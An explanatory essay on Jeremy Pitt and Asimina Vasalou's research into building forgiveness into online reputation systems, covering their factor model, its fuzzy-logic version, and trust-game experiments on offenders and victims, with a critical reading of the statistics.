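# Forgiveness as a way to repair trust online: the models and experiments of Jeremy Pitt and Asimina Vasalou

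## Why reputation systems left no room for forgiveness

Between 2005 and 2008 Asimina Vasalou, a doctoral student at Imperial College London, and her supervisor Jeremy Pitt studied how software could help people forgive one another online. They focused on the trust breakdown, which is the fall in a victim's trust in an offender after an offence. The offender is a member of an online community who breaks its rules or another member's trust, and the victim is the member harmed. Vasalou and Pitt proposed that the community's software should show the victim reasons to forgive and let the victim decide.

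The main test of the idea came at the end of the project, when *In praise of forgiveness* (Vasalou, Hopfensitz and Pitt, 2008) compared an ordinary system of member ratings with two extended versions. One let the offender send an apology. The other also had a "forgiveness component", which showed the victim information suggesting that the offender was trustworthy. An apology restored the victim's trust only if the offender cooperated in a later interaction, whereas the forgiveness component restored it directly after the offence. The offenders had done harm by accident or as an exception, and the researchers never wanted victims to forgive habitual cheats.

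### How a reputation system works

A reputation system is software that collects ratings of members' past behaviour and shows them to people who may deal with those members. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000) compared such systems with trade on a main street, where customers judged a shopkeeper by references, gossip and standing in the community. An internet marketplace is far larger and its members are nearly anonymous, so ratings have to replace these sources. Ratings help people decide whom to trust, give members a reason to behave well, and discourage the dishonest and the incompetent from joining.

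eBay runs one of the oldest and best-known reputation systems. According to eBay's *Feedback and seller ratings*, a buyer can rate a transaction as positive, neutral or negative after a sale and add a short comment. In the basic scheme described by the how-to site Dummies, a positive rating adds a point, a negative one subtracts a point and a neutral one changes nothing. The total appears beside the member's name and stays with the member even if they change their user ID or email address. An eBay tutorial calls it a person's "permanent reputation". A seller with forty positive ratings and one negative has a score of 39, and nobody can tell from that number whether the lost point came from fraud or a packing mistake.

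The system worked, at least roughly. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser examined a large set of eBay data from 1999. Members left feedback more than half the time, although they could have used other people's ratings without leaving any, and a member's profile predicted later performance. The feedback was almost always positive, which presumably made a lone negative rating conspicuous. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated, as one would expect if people reciprocate both praise and complaints.

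### The accidental offender

Vasalou and Pitt accept that ratings had worked up to a point, but note that dishonest members kept finding ways around them. Their own complaint is that ratings also punish honest members who make mistakes. *Reinventing Forgiveness* (Vasalou and Pitt, 2005) gives the example of a seller whose reputation suffers after accidentally delivering the wrong product. A negative rating damages this seller as much as it damages a swindler. Citing experiments by the psychologists Kelln and Ellard (1999), they argue that people who are punished for something they did not intend often become angry and less willing to comply. Online, they may leave, and the community loses members worth keeping.

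Vasalou and Pitt also thought that turning conduct into numbers leaves out the ways people settle an offence offline. There, an offender can apologise or take reparative action, meaning do something to make up for the harm, and the two people can bring the matter to a close. A reputation system also has nothing like a court. It shows members someone's standing, and each member decides alone whether to deal with that person again. Vasalou and Pitt saw a moral problem in giving members this power while taking away the ordinary means of settling an offence.

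Offenders had more of an outlet than the 2005 paper suggests. An O'Reilly guide to eBay notes that members can reply publicly to any comment in their profile. It recommends doing so for damage control, but warns that the first instinct is often to use the reply for revenge. eBay now also lets members ask a buyer to revise feedback. Still, a public reply mostly serves to reassure future customers. It doesn't change the score or give the victim any particular reason to reconsider.

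### What counts as forgiveness

Vasalou and Pitt take their definition of forgiveness from psychology, chiefly from Michael McCullough. After an offence, the victim wants to take revenge on the offender or avoid them, and forgiveness replaces these motives with goodwill. Following Julie Exline, McCullough and colleagues, Vasalou and Pitt add that forgiving does not require forgetting the offence, condoning it, trusting the offender again or releasing them from accountability. A student can forgive a teammate for a late assignment and still think the late penalty is fair. A victim can also forgive one offence without revising their whole opinion of the offender, and older offences may continue to keep trust low.

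They base the definition on the philosopher Margaret Holmgren's moral principle that offender and victim have equal value as people. The victim should therefore assess the offender's actions rather than the offender's worth as a person.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* gives a common account in which the forgiver gives up certain negative emotions, holds back from negative reactions and possibly restores the relationship. It also reports that most philosophers think excusing someone is incompatible with forgiving them. To excuse someone is to see that they were not really to blame, whereas to forgive them is to move on while still holding them culpable. By this standard, a seller who sent the wrong product by honest mistake should be excused, and there may be nothing to forgive. Vasalou and Pitt treat low intent as one more reason to forgive, so their "forgiveness"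 covers both cases. The distinction probably matters little for the design of a website, since the buyer is annoyed and the seller's score drops either way. It does matter for what the research can show, because a victim who learns that an offence was accidental may only have corrected a mistaken belief about the offender, without forgiving them.

The definition separates forgiving from trusting. Someone could forgive a seller fully and still decline to buy from them again. But the later experiment on victims tests whether support for forgiveness restores trust. The link between the two is a hypothesis, and Vasalou presents it as one in her doctoral thesis, *The role of emotions in online social dilemmas*, where she argues from the psychological literature that forgiveness may repair trust.

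### Whether victims should forgive

The case for forgiving depends on how the offender behaves afterwards. Citing Kelln and Ellard again, Vasalou and Pitt report that forgiven offenders may do something constructive, such as volunteering, because they feel in debt to the person who forgave them. This works only if offenders accept responsibility and care about what happened, since otherwise they won't feel that debt.

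They cite Holmgren's 1993 article for the opposing argument, that an offender who escapes punishment also escapes responsibility and is somewhat encouraged to keep doing harm. They answer that victims should forgive responsibly, considering the severity of the offence and the other circumstances. They could also have replied that their own definition allows a victim to forgive and punish at once, so the objection applies only to forgiveness that replaces punishment.

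That reply is harder to use on a site like eBay than in ordinary life, because a negative rating both penalizes the seller and warns other buyers. If a forgiving buyer posts the rating anyway, the seller loses a point despite the buyer's goodwill. If the buyer withholds it, the next customer has less information. Defining forgiveness as a change in motives does not settle whether the buyer should post the rating.

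Later research on offline relationships supports each side under different conditions. Neville (2012), in a dissertation on breaches of trust at work, describes forgiveness as a favour that leads the offender to help both the victim and the wider team in return. Gabriels (2018), reviewing the benefits and drawbacks of forgiving, concludes that the outcomes are generally negative when the offender is likely to exploit it. The victim needs to know which kind of offender they are facing, but cannot learn this from a stranger's score of 39.

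In her thesis, Vasalou concentrates on one-off dealings between anonymous people, such as a buyer and a seller on eBay who never meet again. The victim is unlikely to benefit from the offender's gratitude or to be wronged by the same person again. The benefit and the risk of forgiving pass to whoever deals with the offender next. So the case for building forgiveness into a marketplace has to rest on the good of the community, or on the victim's peace of mind, more than on anything the victim might later gain from the offender.

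Vasalou and Pitt acknowledged other ways the plan could go wrong. Members might learn to manipulate the system and collect forgiveness they did not deserve. Victims might think that forgiving means wiping the slate clean, which is how many people use the word, so the software would need careful wording. Gathering the facts about an offence in one place could also make victims harsher when the offence is serious, and people already tend to be more hostile online than face to face. Vasalou and Pitt called this last argument hypothetical, but thought the existing literature gave enough grounds to take it seriously.

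### DigitalBlush

The work on forgiveness grew out of a wider project called DigitalBlush. Pitt first developed the idea for software agents that trade information. Each agent would carry a marker of embarrassment, based on how its peers evaluated its behaviour, to give finer control than strict security rules. He and Vasalou then extended the idea to communities of people.

The DigitalBlush project was based on the premise that shame and embarrassment restrain behaviour. In its terms, people feel shame when they fall short of their own standards, whether or not anyone is watching, and embarrassment when they fear that others will think badly of them. Both require self-awareness, which anonymous text exchanges do little to produce. The project was meant to make members more aware of themselves and others, attach more value to their identity and reputation, and show them the social effects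 of their actions, while allowing for differences of culture and gender.

Forgiveness entered this research through the appeasement theory of the psychologists Keltner and Buswell, which holds that embarrassment exists because it repairs relationships. A blush shows that the offender knows they have broken a rule, which pacifies the people who see it. They may be amused by a small lapse, and may feel sympathy or forgive after a more serious one. If the blush is the first half of an exchange and the victim's forgiveness is the second, a system that restored only the blush would leave the exchange unfinished.

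Psychology offers some reasons for caution. Shame can make people withdraw and hide, so the community may lose them, as Vasalou and Pitt feared would happen after unjust punishment. Laboratory work on blushing also suggests that it helps an offender only when observers already understand what happened. When the motive is unclear, as it often is in an accidental offence between strangers online, a blush can look like an admission that the act was deliberate.

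DigitalBlush was set in a distance-learning course for students, professors and administrators. Students would work on assignments in teams and rate one another, and failing to deliver promised work would count as an offence. In one invented scenario, a student named Nick hands in a team assignment two days late after a week of exams. His teammates forgive him, and he offers to do more of the next one. The course suits the argument from gratitude much better than a marketplace does, because Nick will work with his teammates again and can repay them.

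Each member would connect to the others through a moral agent, a personal software assistant that advises on whether to forgive but leaves the decision to the member. The agent would also carry the emotional signals that text leaves out. Vasalou and Pitt illustrate the advice with a second scenario, in which Nick delivers poor work to a student called Lidia and she reports it to her agent. The agent shows her what she has gained from working with Nick, that she committed a similar offence a few months earlier, and that this is his first. She decides to give him another chance. The platform was still a preliminary design, and nobody had yet tested it with real users.

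### The order of the work

Vasalou is the first author of the main papers. She and Pitt presented the model of forgiveness at the iTrust conference in Paris in May 2005. In 2006, with Guillaume Piolle, they turned it into a fuzzy inference system, a set of if-then rules whose conditions can hold to a degree between 0 and 1 and whose outputs combine into one number. In *The role of shame, guilt and embarrassment in online social dilemmas*, Vasalou, Joinson and Pitt (2006) tested the premise of DigitalBlush on offenders and found that those whom the software confronted with their own conduct reported stronger emotions of this kind. The experiment on victims, with Astrid Hopfensitz, appeared in June 2008. Imperial College awarded Vasalou her doctorate that month for a thesis that covers both offenders and victims. In *The Application of Forgiveness in Social System Design*, Vasalou, Riegelsberger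 and Joinson (2009) proposed five provisions for designers who want to encourage members to make amends.

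## How the model weighs reasons to forgive

In the 2005 model, the victim's first reaction to an offence is negative. The victim then considers the circumstances, some of which provide motives for goodwill. If these motives are strong enough in total, the victim forgives. Vasalou and Pitt model only the "positive motivations" because, they say, the negative starting point already accounts for vengefulness.

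The label "positive motivation" fits some of the factors badly. One of these is the severity of the offence, since a severe offence gives nobody a reason to forgive. Presumably a mild offence moves the victim far from the negative starting point and a severe one barely moves them. Later in the paper, Vasalou and Pitt say more simply that each factor can raise or lower the probability of forgiveness.

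### The four groups of factors

Vasalou and Pitt state the model in five proposals, which they number 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, and list its eleven factors in appendix tables. Each factor is either high or low, and the tables show every combination of these values within a group of factors.

| Group | Factors | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Offence judgement | Intent, frequency of past offences, severity | 8 |
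| Repair | Apology, reparative action | 8 |
| Relationship | Benefits and costs of past dealings | 8 |
| Empathy | Visible acknowledgement, past interaction, victim's proneness to embarrassment, victim's similar past offences | 32 |

Each of the last three groups also takes the offence judgement, high or low, as an input, which doubles its number of combinations.

To judge the offence, the victim considers how much harm the offender did, whether they meant it and whether they have offended before. Nick's late team assignment counts as severe because it will probably lower the whole team's grade. The other two factors favour him, since his exams explain the delay and his earlier work was on time.

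The model doesn't specify whether an offence still counts towards the frequency of offences after the victim has forgiven it. In *From Trust and Forgiveness to Social Capital and Justice*, Pitt (2016) later compared a repaired relationship to a healed bone that still aches in cold weather. He suggested that a future version of the model might forgive without quite forgetting, so that people could be more cautious when the stakes are high.

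Under the proposal on repair, the victim forgives if the offender apologises, takes reparative action at least as great as the offence, or both. In Vasalou and Pitt's example, Nick contributes poor work to a final project. He apologises when his teammates confront him and spends the next few days rewriting his part. Later that week, they email to thank him. The proposal gives no unit for comparing the rewriting with the offence. Vasalou and Pitt acknowledge that someone still has to work out how much a good deed weighs against a severe and repeated offence.

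The relationship group covers what the victim has gained and lost from earlier dealings with the offender. When Nick hands in mediocre work, his teammates remember that he has always paid attention to detail, and they forgive him. Friends and long-standing business partners have plenty of such history, but this part of the model has very little effect for a buyer and a seller who have never met.

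Empathy is the most elaborate group of reasons. It includes "empathic embarrassment", the milder embarrassment people feel when they imagine themselves in an offender's place. According to the psychology that Vasalou and Pitt cite, victims feel more of it when the offender is visibly embarrassed, when the two have met before or are alike, and when the victim embarrasses easily. How easily the victim embarrasses matters less if the offender is intensely embarrassed. Victims also empathise more if they have done something similar. So when Nick is visibly embarrassed about his mediocre work, his teammate Lidia, who has been in the same situation, is more inclined to forgive him.

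Two of the empathy factors describe the victim rather than the offender's behaviour. This is reasonable as psychology, since two people can react differently to the same late assignment. But the moral agent is supposed to advise when forgiveness is *appropriate*, and being easily embarrassed doesn't mean Lidia ought to forgive Nick more readily than a less sensitive teammate would. Her own similar offence is a better reason, because if she refused to forgive Nick, she would be holding him to a standard she had failed to meet. The model treats both factors alike, as predictors of forgiveness, and uses the prediction as advice.

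### Why the offence judgement comes first

Vasalou and Pitt give the offence judgement the most weight. The model first calculates a forgiveness percentage from intent, frequency and severity, then calculates percentages for repair, relationship and empathy and compares each with the first. They justify this order with the example of an apology. A truthful apology may be enough after a minor offence, but it may not be after a serious one. This order also corrects the proposal on repair, which, taken literally, would let an apology alone earn forgiveness for any offence.

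The example doesn't quite show that every table needs to include the offence judgement, because plain addition also produces the result Vasalou and Pitt want. Suppose an apology always adds 20 points and a victim forgives at 50. The apology then raises the score for a minor offence from 40 to 60, which is enough, and the score for a serious one from 10 to 30, which isn't.

They have a better argument elsewhere in the paper, where they say that a long history of severe and intentional offences should eliminate empathy. The offender's visible embarrassment would then count after a small offence but not after a bad one. A table that combines embarrassment with the offence judgement can represent this, but a model that gives embarrassment a fixed number of points cannot.

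The paper has no rule for combining the four percentages into one. A severe offence would lower all four, so a simple average would count it several times. Vasalou and Pitt may have intended this when they gave the offence judgement the most weight, but they don't say how much extra weight it should have.

### How formal the 2005 model is

The proposals use letters for the offender and the victim, join conditions with AND and OR, and in one place compare two actions with a "greater than or equal to" sign. The tables are more useful because a community could realistically fill them in. A single table of eleven high-or-low factors would need 2,048 rows, but Vasalou and Pitt split the factors into groups, which reduces the total to 56.

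But all 56 combinations end in a percent sign with the number left blank. Nick's late assignment corresponds to one of the first eight (low intent, low frequency, high severity), so the model produces no result for it.

Vasalou and Pitt planned to get numbers from two surveys of the distance-learning community they were designing the system for. One would ask members open-ended questions about what counts as an offence, because communities judge offences differently. A false persona may be a minor matter on eBay and a serious one in an emotional-support group. The other survey would ask how forgivable an offence is at different levels of intent, severity and frequency. Those ratings would fill the eight blanks for the offence judgement. Vasalou and Pitt name no source for the other 48.

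The model specifies which facts to consider and roughly in what order. It can't yet calculate anything, and Vasalou and Pitt describe it as a foundation for a computational model.

### The fuzzy version

If each factor can only be high or low, someone also has to decide exactly when a late assignment becomes a severe offence, and a tiny difference near that line can change the answer completely.

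In a project at Imperial's Department of Computing, Guillaume Piolle turned the theoretical model, which Piolle credits to Vasalou, into a computational one (*Forgiveness in multi-agent systems*, 2005). Piolle then built it as a reusable software component and ran it in a simulated society. The social and psychological context significantly affected both how the simulated members forgave and how well their society performed. This shows that the component responds to its inputs, but it can't show that people forgive in the same way, because the model determined how the simulated members forgave.

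Vasalou, Pitt and Piolle (2006), in *From theory to practice*, then presented the model as a fuzzy inference system and applied it to one scenario. A related paper, *Proposing new ways of resolving online conflicts*, offers the theory and the working model as an addition to existing reputation systems. Pitt and A. Nowak later wrote in *The Reinvention of Social Capital for Socio-Technical Systems* (Technology and Society, 2017) that the system could tell intentional offences from unintentional ones, recognise degrees of seriousness, and distinguish trust in a stranger from trust based on experience. They count twelve inputs, one more than the 2005 tables contain. The extra one may be the severity of past offences or the similarity between offender and victim, both of which Vasalou and Pitt discuss in 2005 but leave out of the tables.

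The 2006 paper cites the engineer Michio Sugeno's work on fuzzy control. In a Sugeno system an offence can be severe to degree 0.8 and mild to degree 0.2 at the same time. Every rule applies to the extent that its conditions hold, and the system takes a weighted average of the rules' outputs:

output = sum of (rule weight × rule output) ÷ sum of rule weights

The following illustration uses two factors, severity and intent, and none of its figures come from Vasalou, Pitt and Piolle. The degree to which a factor is low is 1 minus the degree to which it is high, and a rule's weight is the product of the degrees to which its two conditions hold. Suppose a seller sends the wrong medicine by mistake, so severity is 0.8 and intent is 0.2.

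| Severity | Intent | Rule weight | Rule output (%) | Weight × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 90 | 14.4 |
| High | Low | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 60 | 38.4 |
| Low | High | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 40 | 1.6 |
| High | High | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 10 | 1.6 |

The weights add up to 1 and the last column adds up to 56, so the forgiveness score is 56%. Most of that score comes from the second rule, which describes a serious accident. If intent is 0.9, meaning the seller almost certainly acted on purpose, most of the weight shifts to the last rule and the score falls to 21%.

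The fuzzy version's advantage over the 2005 tables is clearest near the middle of the scale. With a cut-off at 0.5, raising intent from 0.49 to 0.51 would drop this seller from 60% to 10%. In the fuzzy version, the same change lowers the result by one percentage point.

The meaning of a 56% score is less clear, because Vasalou and Pitt write in 2005 about both the probability that a victim forgives and the extent to which they forgive. A 56% chance of forgiving completely is different from certainly forgiving, but only by about half. A moral agent would also need a threshold to turn the score into advice, which would bring back some of the abruptness that the fuzzy rules removed.

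### Whether people add up their reasons

In the illustration, going from low to high severity always lowers the output by 30 points, and going from low to high intent always lowers it by 50. The calculation therefore reduces to 90 − 30 × severity − 50 × intent, which gives the same 56 and 21.

A designer who thought a serious and deliberate offence unforgivable could change the last output from 10 to 0. The accidental offender's score would fall only from 56% to about 54%, while the deliberate offender's would fall from 21% to about 14%. So the fuzzy system can add reasons together or let one reason change the force of another, depending on the numbers someone puts into it.

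If the model's numbers are meant to reflect how people forgive, some evidence can guide the choice between adding and averaging reasons. *Mathematics of Forgiveness* (2002) reports two experiments on which of these people do. Participants judged how willing they would be to forgive based on the offender's intent, whether the offender apologized, and how far the consequences had been undone. If people add reasons, even a weak apology always helps, but if they average them, it can make a victim who was already inclined to forgive less willing to do so, just as a mediocre mark lowers a good student's average.

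The first experiment left out some of the information, and the second varied how credible it was. Both changes help to distinguish averaging from adding, because a missing or doubtful fact gives the other facts more influence in an average but not in a sum. Both experiments clearly favoured adding.

The Sugeno formula is compatible with this result. Although the formula is an average, it averages over rules, and in the illustration this gives the same answer as adding up the reasons. The 2005 paper has no rule for combining its four percentages, and the result is relevant to choosing one. Averaging them could let a weak apology make a victim less willing to forgive, contrary to what the experiments found. Adding up the points that each group contributes would avoid this.

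The claim that an offender's history can be bad enough to eliminate empathy fits less well with simply adding up the reasons to forgive. The experiments didn't test this claim directly, because they varied neither empathy nor the offender's history.

People may not all combine reasons in the same way. *Mapping Positions on Forgiving an Aggressor in Sport* describes an experiment on the same kind of judgement, with intent, apology and consequences as the factors. The researchers sorted participants into three clusters, named for how willing their members were to forgive and whether they combined the factors additively.

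### Whose weights to use

Differences between people are a problem for the planned survey, which would have given the whole community one set of ratings. Vasalou and Pitt cite a study of romantic relationships by Boon and Sulsky (1997), in which participants judged offences by severity, intent and whether the offender could have avoided them. The participants agreed less about how to weigh these when deciding whether to forgive. Vasalou and Pitt take this as a sign of how complicated the weighting is, but it is also a reason to doubt that there is a consensus for the survey to find.

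Girard and Mullet (1997), in *Forgiveness in Adolescents, Young, Middle-Aged, and Older Adults*, studied 236 people and varied six circumstances: intent, severity, apology, whether the consequences had been cancelled, closeness to the offender, and the attitude of others. Willingness to forgive rose with age, and age also changed the effect of some circumstances. In a course with both students and professors, an average rating might therefore describe neither group well. The model covers all six circumstances except the attitude of others, which is missing from the 2005 tables even though an online community has many onlookers.

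Each member could instead have their own weights. Vasalou and Pitt want the moral agent to acquire intelligence over time, and it could presumably learn from its owner's decisions. But an agent trained on an unforgiving person's decisions would advise that person not to forgive, defeating its purpose. With community weights, the agent can at least show a harsh member that most others would be more lenient. This treats the majority's view as the right one, which Vasalou and Pitt justify only by the need to fit the rules to each community.

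### What to show the victim

The victim makes the final decision, so the facts that the moral agent displays may matter more than the percentage behind them. Lidia's agent shows her three facts, each from a different group: her gains from working with Nick (relationship), her own similar offence (empathy), and his clean record (offence judgement). All three favour Nick. The agent doesn't show her how bad the work was, whether he was careless on purpose, or what she has lost by working with him.

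An agent that leaves out the unfavourable facts avoids making victims of severe offences harsher, a danger Vasalou and Pitt raise. But a victim who relied on it would get a flattering picture of every offender, including those who deserve punishment.

One compromise would be to calculate the score from all the facts and display the favourable ones only when the score is high. Victims of serious offences would then see no advice. They would probably soon learn what that meant, and might judge the offender more harshly as a result.

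## What the experiments found about offenders and victims

Vasalou studied offenders and victims in separate experiments. In 2006 she and her co-authors gave students a chance to profit at a stranger's expense, and tested whether a short message would make them feel bad about it and behave better. In 2007 and 2008 she tested what restores victims' trust.

### The trust game

The 2006 experiment used a trust game, in which one player risks points by sending them to another, who then chooses how many to return. The first mover starts with 150 points and the second mover with 100. The first mover can keep everything, which ends the round, or send 50 points to the second mover. The software multiplies those 50 points by six, so the second mover receives 300 and can return anything from 0 to 300 in steps of 25.

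| What the players do | First mover ends with | Second mover ends with |
|---|---|---|
| First mover keeps the 50 | 150 | 100 |
| First mover sends 50, gets nothing back | 100 | 400 |
| First mover sends 50, gets 50 back | 150 | 350 |
| First mover sends 50, gets 150 back | 250 | 250 |

Sending the points takes trust, because a purely selfish second mover who will never meet the first mover again keeps all 300. A first mover who expects this keeps the 50, and both players end up with less than an even split would have given them.

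Vasalou and colleagues counted any return below 150 points as a defection. This is a fairly strict standard, because a second mover who returns 100 points still counts as an offender, even though the first mover ends up with 200 points, 50 more than if they had sent nothing.

### Confronting offenders with what they did

Vasalou and her co-authors started from the DigitalBlush premise that offenders online feel too little shame or guilt because they are barely aware of themselves. Laboratory researchers often use a mirror to make people more self-aware. Beer and colleagues (2002) showed participants recordings of their own improper conduct, and those who had reported no emotion about it then reported embarrassment.

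Vasalou and her co-authors wanted a text version of the same thing. They did not propose tying accounts to real names, which would have deprived members of the benefits of anonymity.

Fifty-six undergraduates played the game in a dimly lit room under pseudonyms. Software played the first mover and always sent the 50 points, but participants believed that the first mover was a person at another British university and that chance had made them second movers. Each round, they seemed to have a new partner, so they had no reason to build a reputation. They played two rounds, though they thought there might be a third.

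The researchers analysed only the forty students who defected, twenty in each condition. One group saw a message immediately after making a low transfer. The message addressed them by pseudonym and told them they had shared less than half of their gains, although they owed those gains to the other player's "initial donation". They could no longer change the transfer. The other group saw no message.

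After each round the students rated eight emotions from 1 to 5, and the researchers added up the scores for shame, guilt and embarrassment. The students could also type a final message to their partner. Vasalou and a second rater scored each message from 1 to 5 for how apologetic it was and again for how much it made excuses, then added the two scores together.

| Measure (average) | Round | No message | Message | U | Two-tailed p |
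|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points returned (0–300) | 1 | 56 | 61 | 185 | 0.68 |
| Points returned (0–300) | 2 | 44 | 81 | 132.5 | 0.07 |
| Shame, guilt and embarrassment (3–15) | 1 | 4.50 | 6.70 | 85 | 0.002 |
| Shame, guilt and embarrassment (3–15) | 2 | 4.40 | 5.30 | 152 | 0.19 |
| Apology and excuses (2–10) | 1 | 2.78 | 4.60 | 116 | 0.02 |
| Apology and excuses (2–10) | 2 | 2.88 | 3.88 | 152 | 0.19 |

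U comes from a Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every person in one group with every person in the other and counts how often the person from one group scores higher. Twenty people in each group make 400 pairs, so a U of 200 means that neither group tends to score higher, and smaller values mean a clearer difference. The p-values are calculated from the published U values using the usual normal approximation, not taken from the published results. Each is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the message had no effect.

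The first-round results are credible, since the two groups returned similar amounts before anyone saw a message. Afterwards, the students who saw the message reported more shame, guilt and embarrassment, and their final messages were more apologetic or made more excuses. The feelings were mild, however. Their total of 6.70 averages about 2.2 for each emotion on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.5 for students who saw no message.

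### Whether offenders behaved better

The effect on behaviour is less certain. Vasalou and her co-authors report that the second-round difference in points returned was significant at the 5% level, but the U of 132.5 is significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. With groups of this size, U has to be about 139 or lower for a one-tailed test and about 127 or lower for a two-tailed test.

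A one-tailed test is defensible here because the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect. They also seem to have used one to check whether the message had increased self-awareness, since that result reaches their stated 1% level only if the test is one-tailed. But they don't mention one-tailed tests, and a reader would normally assume two-tailed ones. Correcting for tied scores would slightly lower the p-value for the amounts returned, but the result would pass a two-tailed test only if about half the participants had returned exactly the same amount.

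A more serious problem is that the paper lists the second-round result for apologies as significant with a U of 152, but lists the emotion result for the same round as not significant with the same U. One of the figures is probably a misprint. Different numbers of ties could in principle make only one of the results significant, but a U of 152 gives a p-value of about 0.10 even on a one-tailed test.

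Vasalou and her co-authors had predicted that offenders who behaved better in the second round would no longer need to apologise more than the others. They report in their results section that these offenders still needed to, so the paper's summary overstates the results when it says that all the hypotheses were confirmed.

If the effect on behaviour is real, it is modest. Students who saw the message returned 20 points more in the second round than in the first, while the others returned about 12 points fewer. So a good part of the final 37-point gap arose because the students without a message became less generous. In the second round, the average offender who had read the message returned 81 points, only slightly more than half of an equal share, and was still defecting by the researchers' standard.

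The extra points also went to someone new. The partner from the first round, whom the participant had shortchanged, got nothing. So the experiment measured whether offenders comply better with a norm after a reminder, not whether they make amends to the victim. The apology score has a similar limitation because it combines apologies with excuses, which can be a way of refusing responsibility.

### Why the message might have worked

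Vasalou and her co-authors attribute the change to self-awareness, and the students who saw the message reported more of it on a questionnaire. But the message also told them that half was the expected share and that somebody was keeping track. Some may have returned more in the second round to avoid another telling-off. A third group that read, for instance, only a neutral statement of how many points they had sent could have helped to separate these explanations.

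It is also unclear which emotion the message produced, because the 2006 analysis added guilt, shame and embarrassment into one score. According to Hopfensitz (2017), in *Seeing and knowing others*, guilt is about an action and can lead a person to compensate for it, whereas shame is about being a bad person and makes people want to hide. The score therefore can't show whether the message makes people repair things or drives them away.

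Hopfensitz describes an experiment with Ernesto Reuben in which some players grew angry after being punished for breaking a norm. The angry players who also felt shame and guilt were less likely to punish back. Some people will presumably resent an on-screen reproach too, since it is a mild punishment. The 2006 questionnaire included anger, but Vasalou and her co-authors report only the combined score for shame, guilt and embarrassment.

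The students also knowingly took advantage of a stranger, whereas Vasalou and Pitt had designed their model for accidental offenders. Someone who returns 50 points out of 300 could not have done so by mistake. In the experiments on victims, by contrast, the offenders meant well or had lapsed once.

### Whether an apology restores trust

Vasalou, Hopfensitz and Pitt (2007), in *Is an apology enough?*, looked at a victim dealing with someone who had offended unintentionally and was otherwise a good member of the community. They compared two systems. One displayed the offender's unblemished reputation score from earlier dealings with other members. The other displayed the same kind of score and also showed the victim the offender's apology and regret.

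With the second system, victims regained their trust only when the offender both apologized and acted to repair the harm. In 2008, Vasalou and colleagues similarly found that an apology had no effect until the offender cooperated in a later interaction.

An unblemished score was good evidence that the offence was out of character, but it was not enough. One likely reason is that people trust their own experience over other people's ratings. Hopfensitz cites an experiment by Molleman and colleagues (2013) in which participants could rely on either, and gave more weight to first-hand experience, especially when the two conflicted. A victim's experience always conflicts with an unblemished score, because the score reflects everybody else's good experiences.

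The weakness of the apology is easier to understand. An offender gives up points by cooperating but nothing by apologising, and a cheat can apologise as easily as an honest person. But cooperation alone doesn't seem to explain the recovery either. If offenders behaved alike under both systems in 2007, victims who saw only the score also saw the offender make amends, and that should have restored their trust as well. The apology apparently changed what the later cooperation meant to the victim. After an apology, a fair return looks like someone keeping their word, when it might otherwise be luck or a change of tactics.

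This result conflicts with part of the 2005 model, in which an apology, a reparative action or both can earn forgiveness. In these experiments, an apology had no effect until the offender cooperated. But this doesn't settle whether the model is wrong, because the model predicts forgiveness and the experiments measured trust. A victim might have forgiven the offender on reading the apology but still waited for evidence before taking another risk.

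If an apology works only after the offender cooperates in a further interaction, it can't work in the one-off dealings that interested Vasalou, where the buyer never returns. A seller could perhaps make amends within the same sale, with a refund or a replacement, but the victim might not value that as much as a second fair deal.

### The forgiveness component

The 2008 experiment tested three systems: a plain reputation system, one with an apology forum, and one with ratings, the forum and the forgiveness component. According to her thesis, Vasalou built the component from the formal model of forgiveness to give victims reasons to forgive. The component's favourable information reflected the system's assessment of the offender.

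| System | Trust directly after the offence | Trust in a later interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation and apology forum | Not restored by an apology | Restored if the offender cooperates |
| Reputation, apology forum and forgiveness component | Restored | Restored |

Hopfensitz writes that this experiment used the same paradigm as her earlier work on emotion and punishment. In a trust game, the victim is the first mover, who has sent points and got too little back. The component matters in practice because it acts before the victim has to decide whether to risk anything again. With an apology alone, the victim has to take that risk before the offender gets a chance to cooperate. If the victim refuses, even an honest offender can't prove the apology was sincere.

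Giving victims the information directly after the offence may also have helped by reaching them before their anger built up. Hopfensitz describes an experiment, with Gershon Ben-Shakhar and others, that measured players' skin conductance after a partner treated them unfairly. The players' anger did not necessarily peak at once, and could build up while they waited to decide on a punishment. Vasalou and her co-authors don't test this explanation, but delaying the information by a few minutes would be an easy way to do so.

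### Whether victims forgave or changed their minds

The component was added to the apology forum, so the experiment shows what it contributes when the victim may also have an apology, but not how well it works alone. This matters because many offenders never apologise, and some don't know they have done anything wrong. A fourth system, with the component but no apology forum, would have tested how well the component works in those cases. It would also have shown whether the component and the forum help each other, since victims may believe favourable information about an offender more readily when the offender has just apologised.

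A harder problem is that the component did three things at once, any of which could have raised trust. It gave the victim favourable facts, presented them as reasons to forgive, and conveyed the system's assessment that the offender was trustworthy.

The facts alone might be enough to restore trust. Suppose one seller in five is a cheat who shortchanges every buyer, and the other four each shortchange a buyer by accident once in twenty sales. A buyer who has just been shortchanged would reasonably put the odds at five to one that the seller is a cheat. If the software then shows the buyer facts about the seller that are twenty times as common among honest sellers as among cheats, the odds return to the original one to four. The buyer's trust has fully recovered, though the buyer may be just as angry as before.

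These figures are invented, but the same could be true of the 2008 result. Restored trust fits equally well with a victim who has forgiven the offender and one who has unemotionally revised an estimate. An experiment could test whether forgiveness made a difference by showing two groups of victims the same facts, mentioning forgiveness to only one group, and then asking both about their trust and their wish to retaliate.

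Which explanation is right may not matter much to a marketplace designer who wants buyers to give honest sellers another chance. But if the facts alone explain the result, the designer can skip forgiveness and build a more detailed reputation system that shows why a seller lost a point and how unusual the loss was.

### Offenders who deserved another chance

All the offenders in the victim experiments deserved trust. Vasalou and her co-authors wanted to know which system lets a victim *fairly* assess an offender, and for these offenders a rise in trust is a fairer assessment. If the offender were a habitual cheat, the same rise would be a failure. The experiments included no cheats, so they can't show whether a component helps victims judge people correctly or makes them more trusting of everybody.

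The apology results may not apply to deliberate offenders, since Fischbacher and Utikal (2010) found that apologising after a clearly intentional offence led to more punishment than staying silent.

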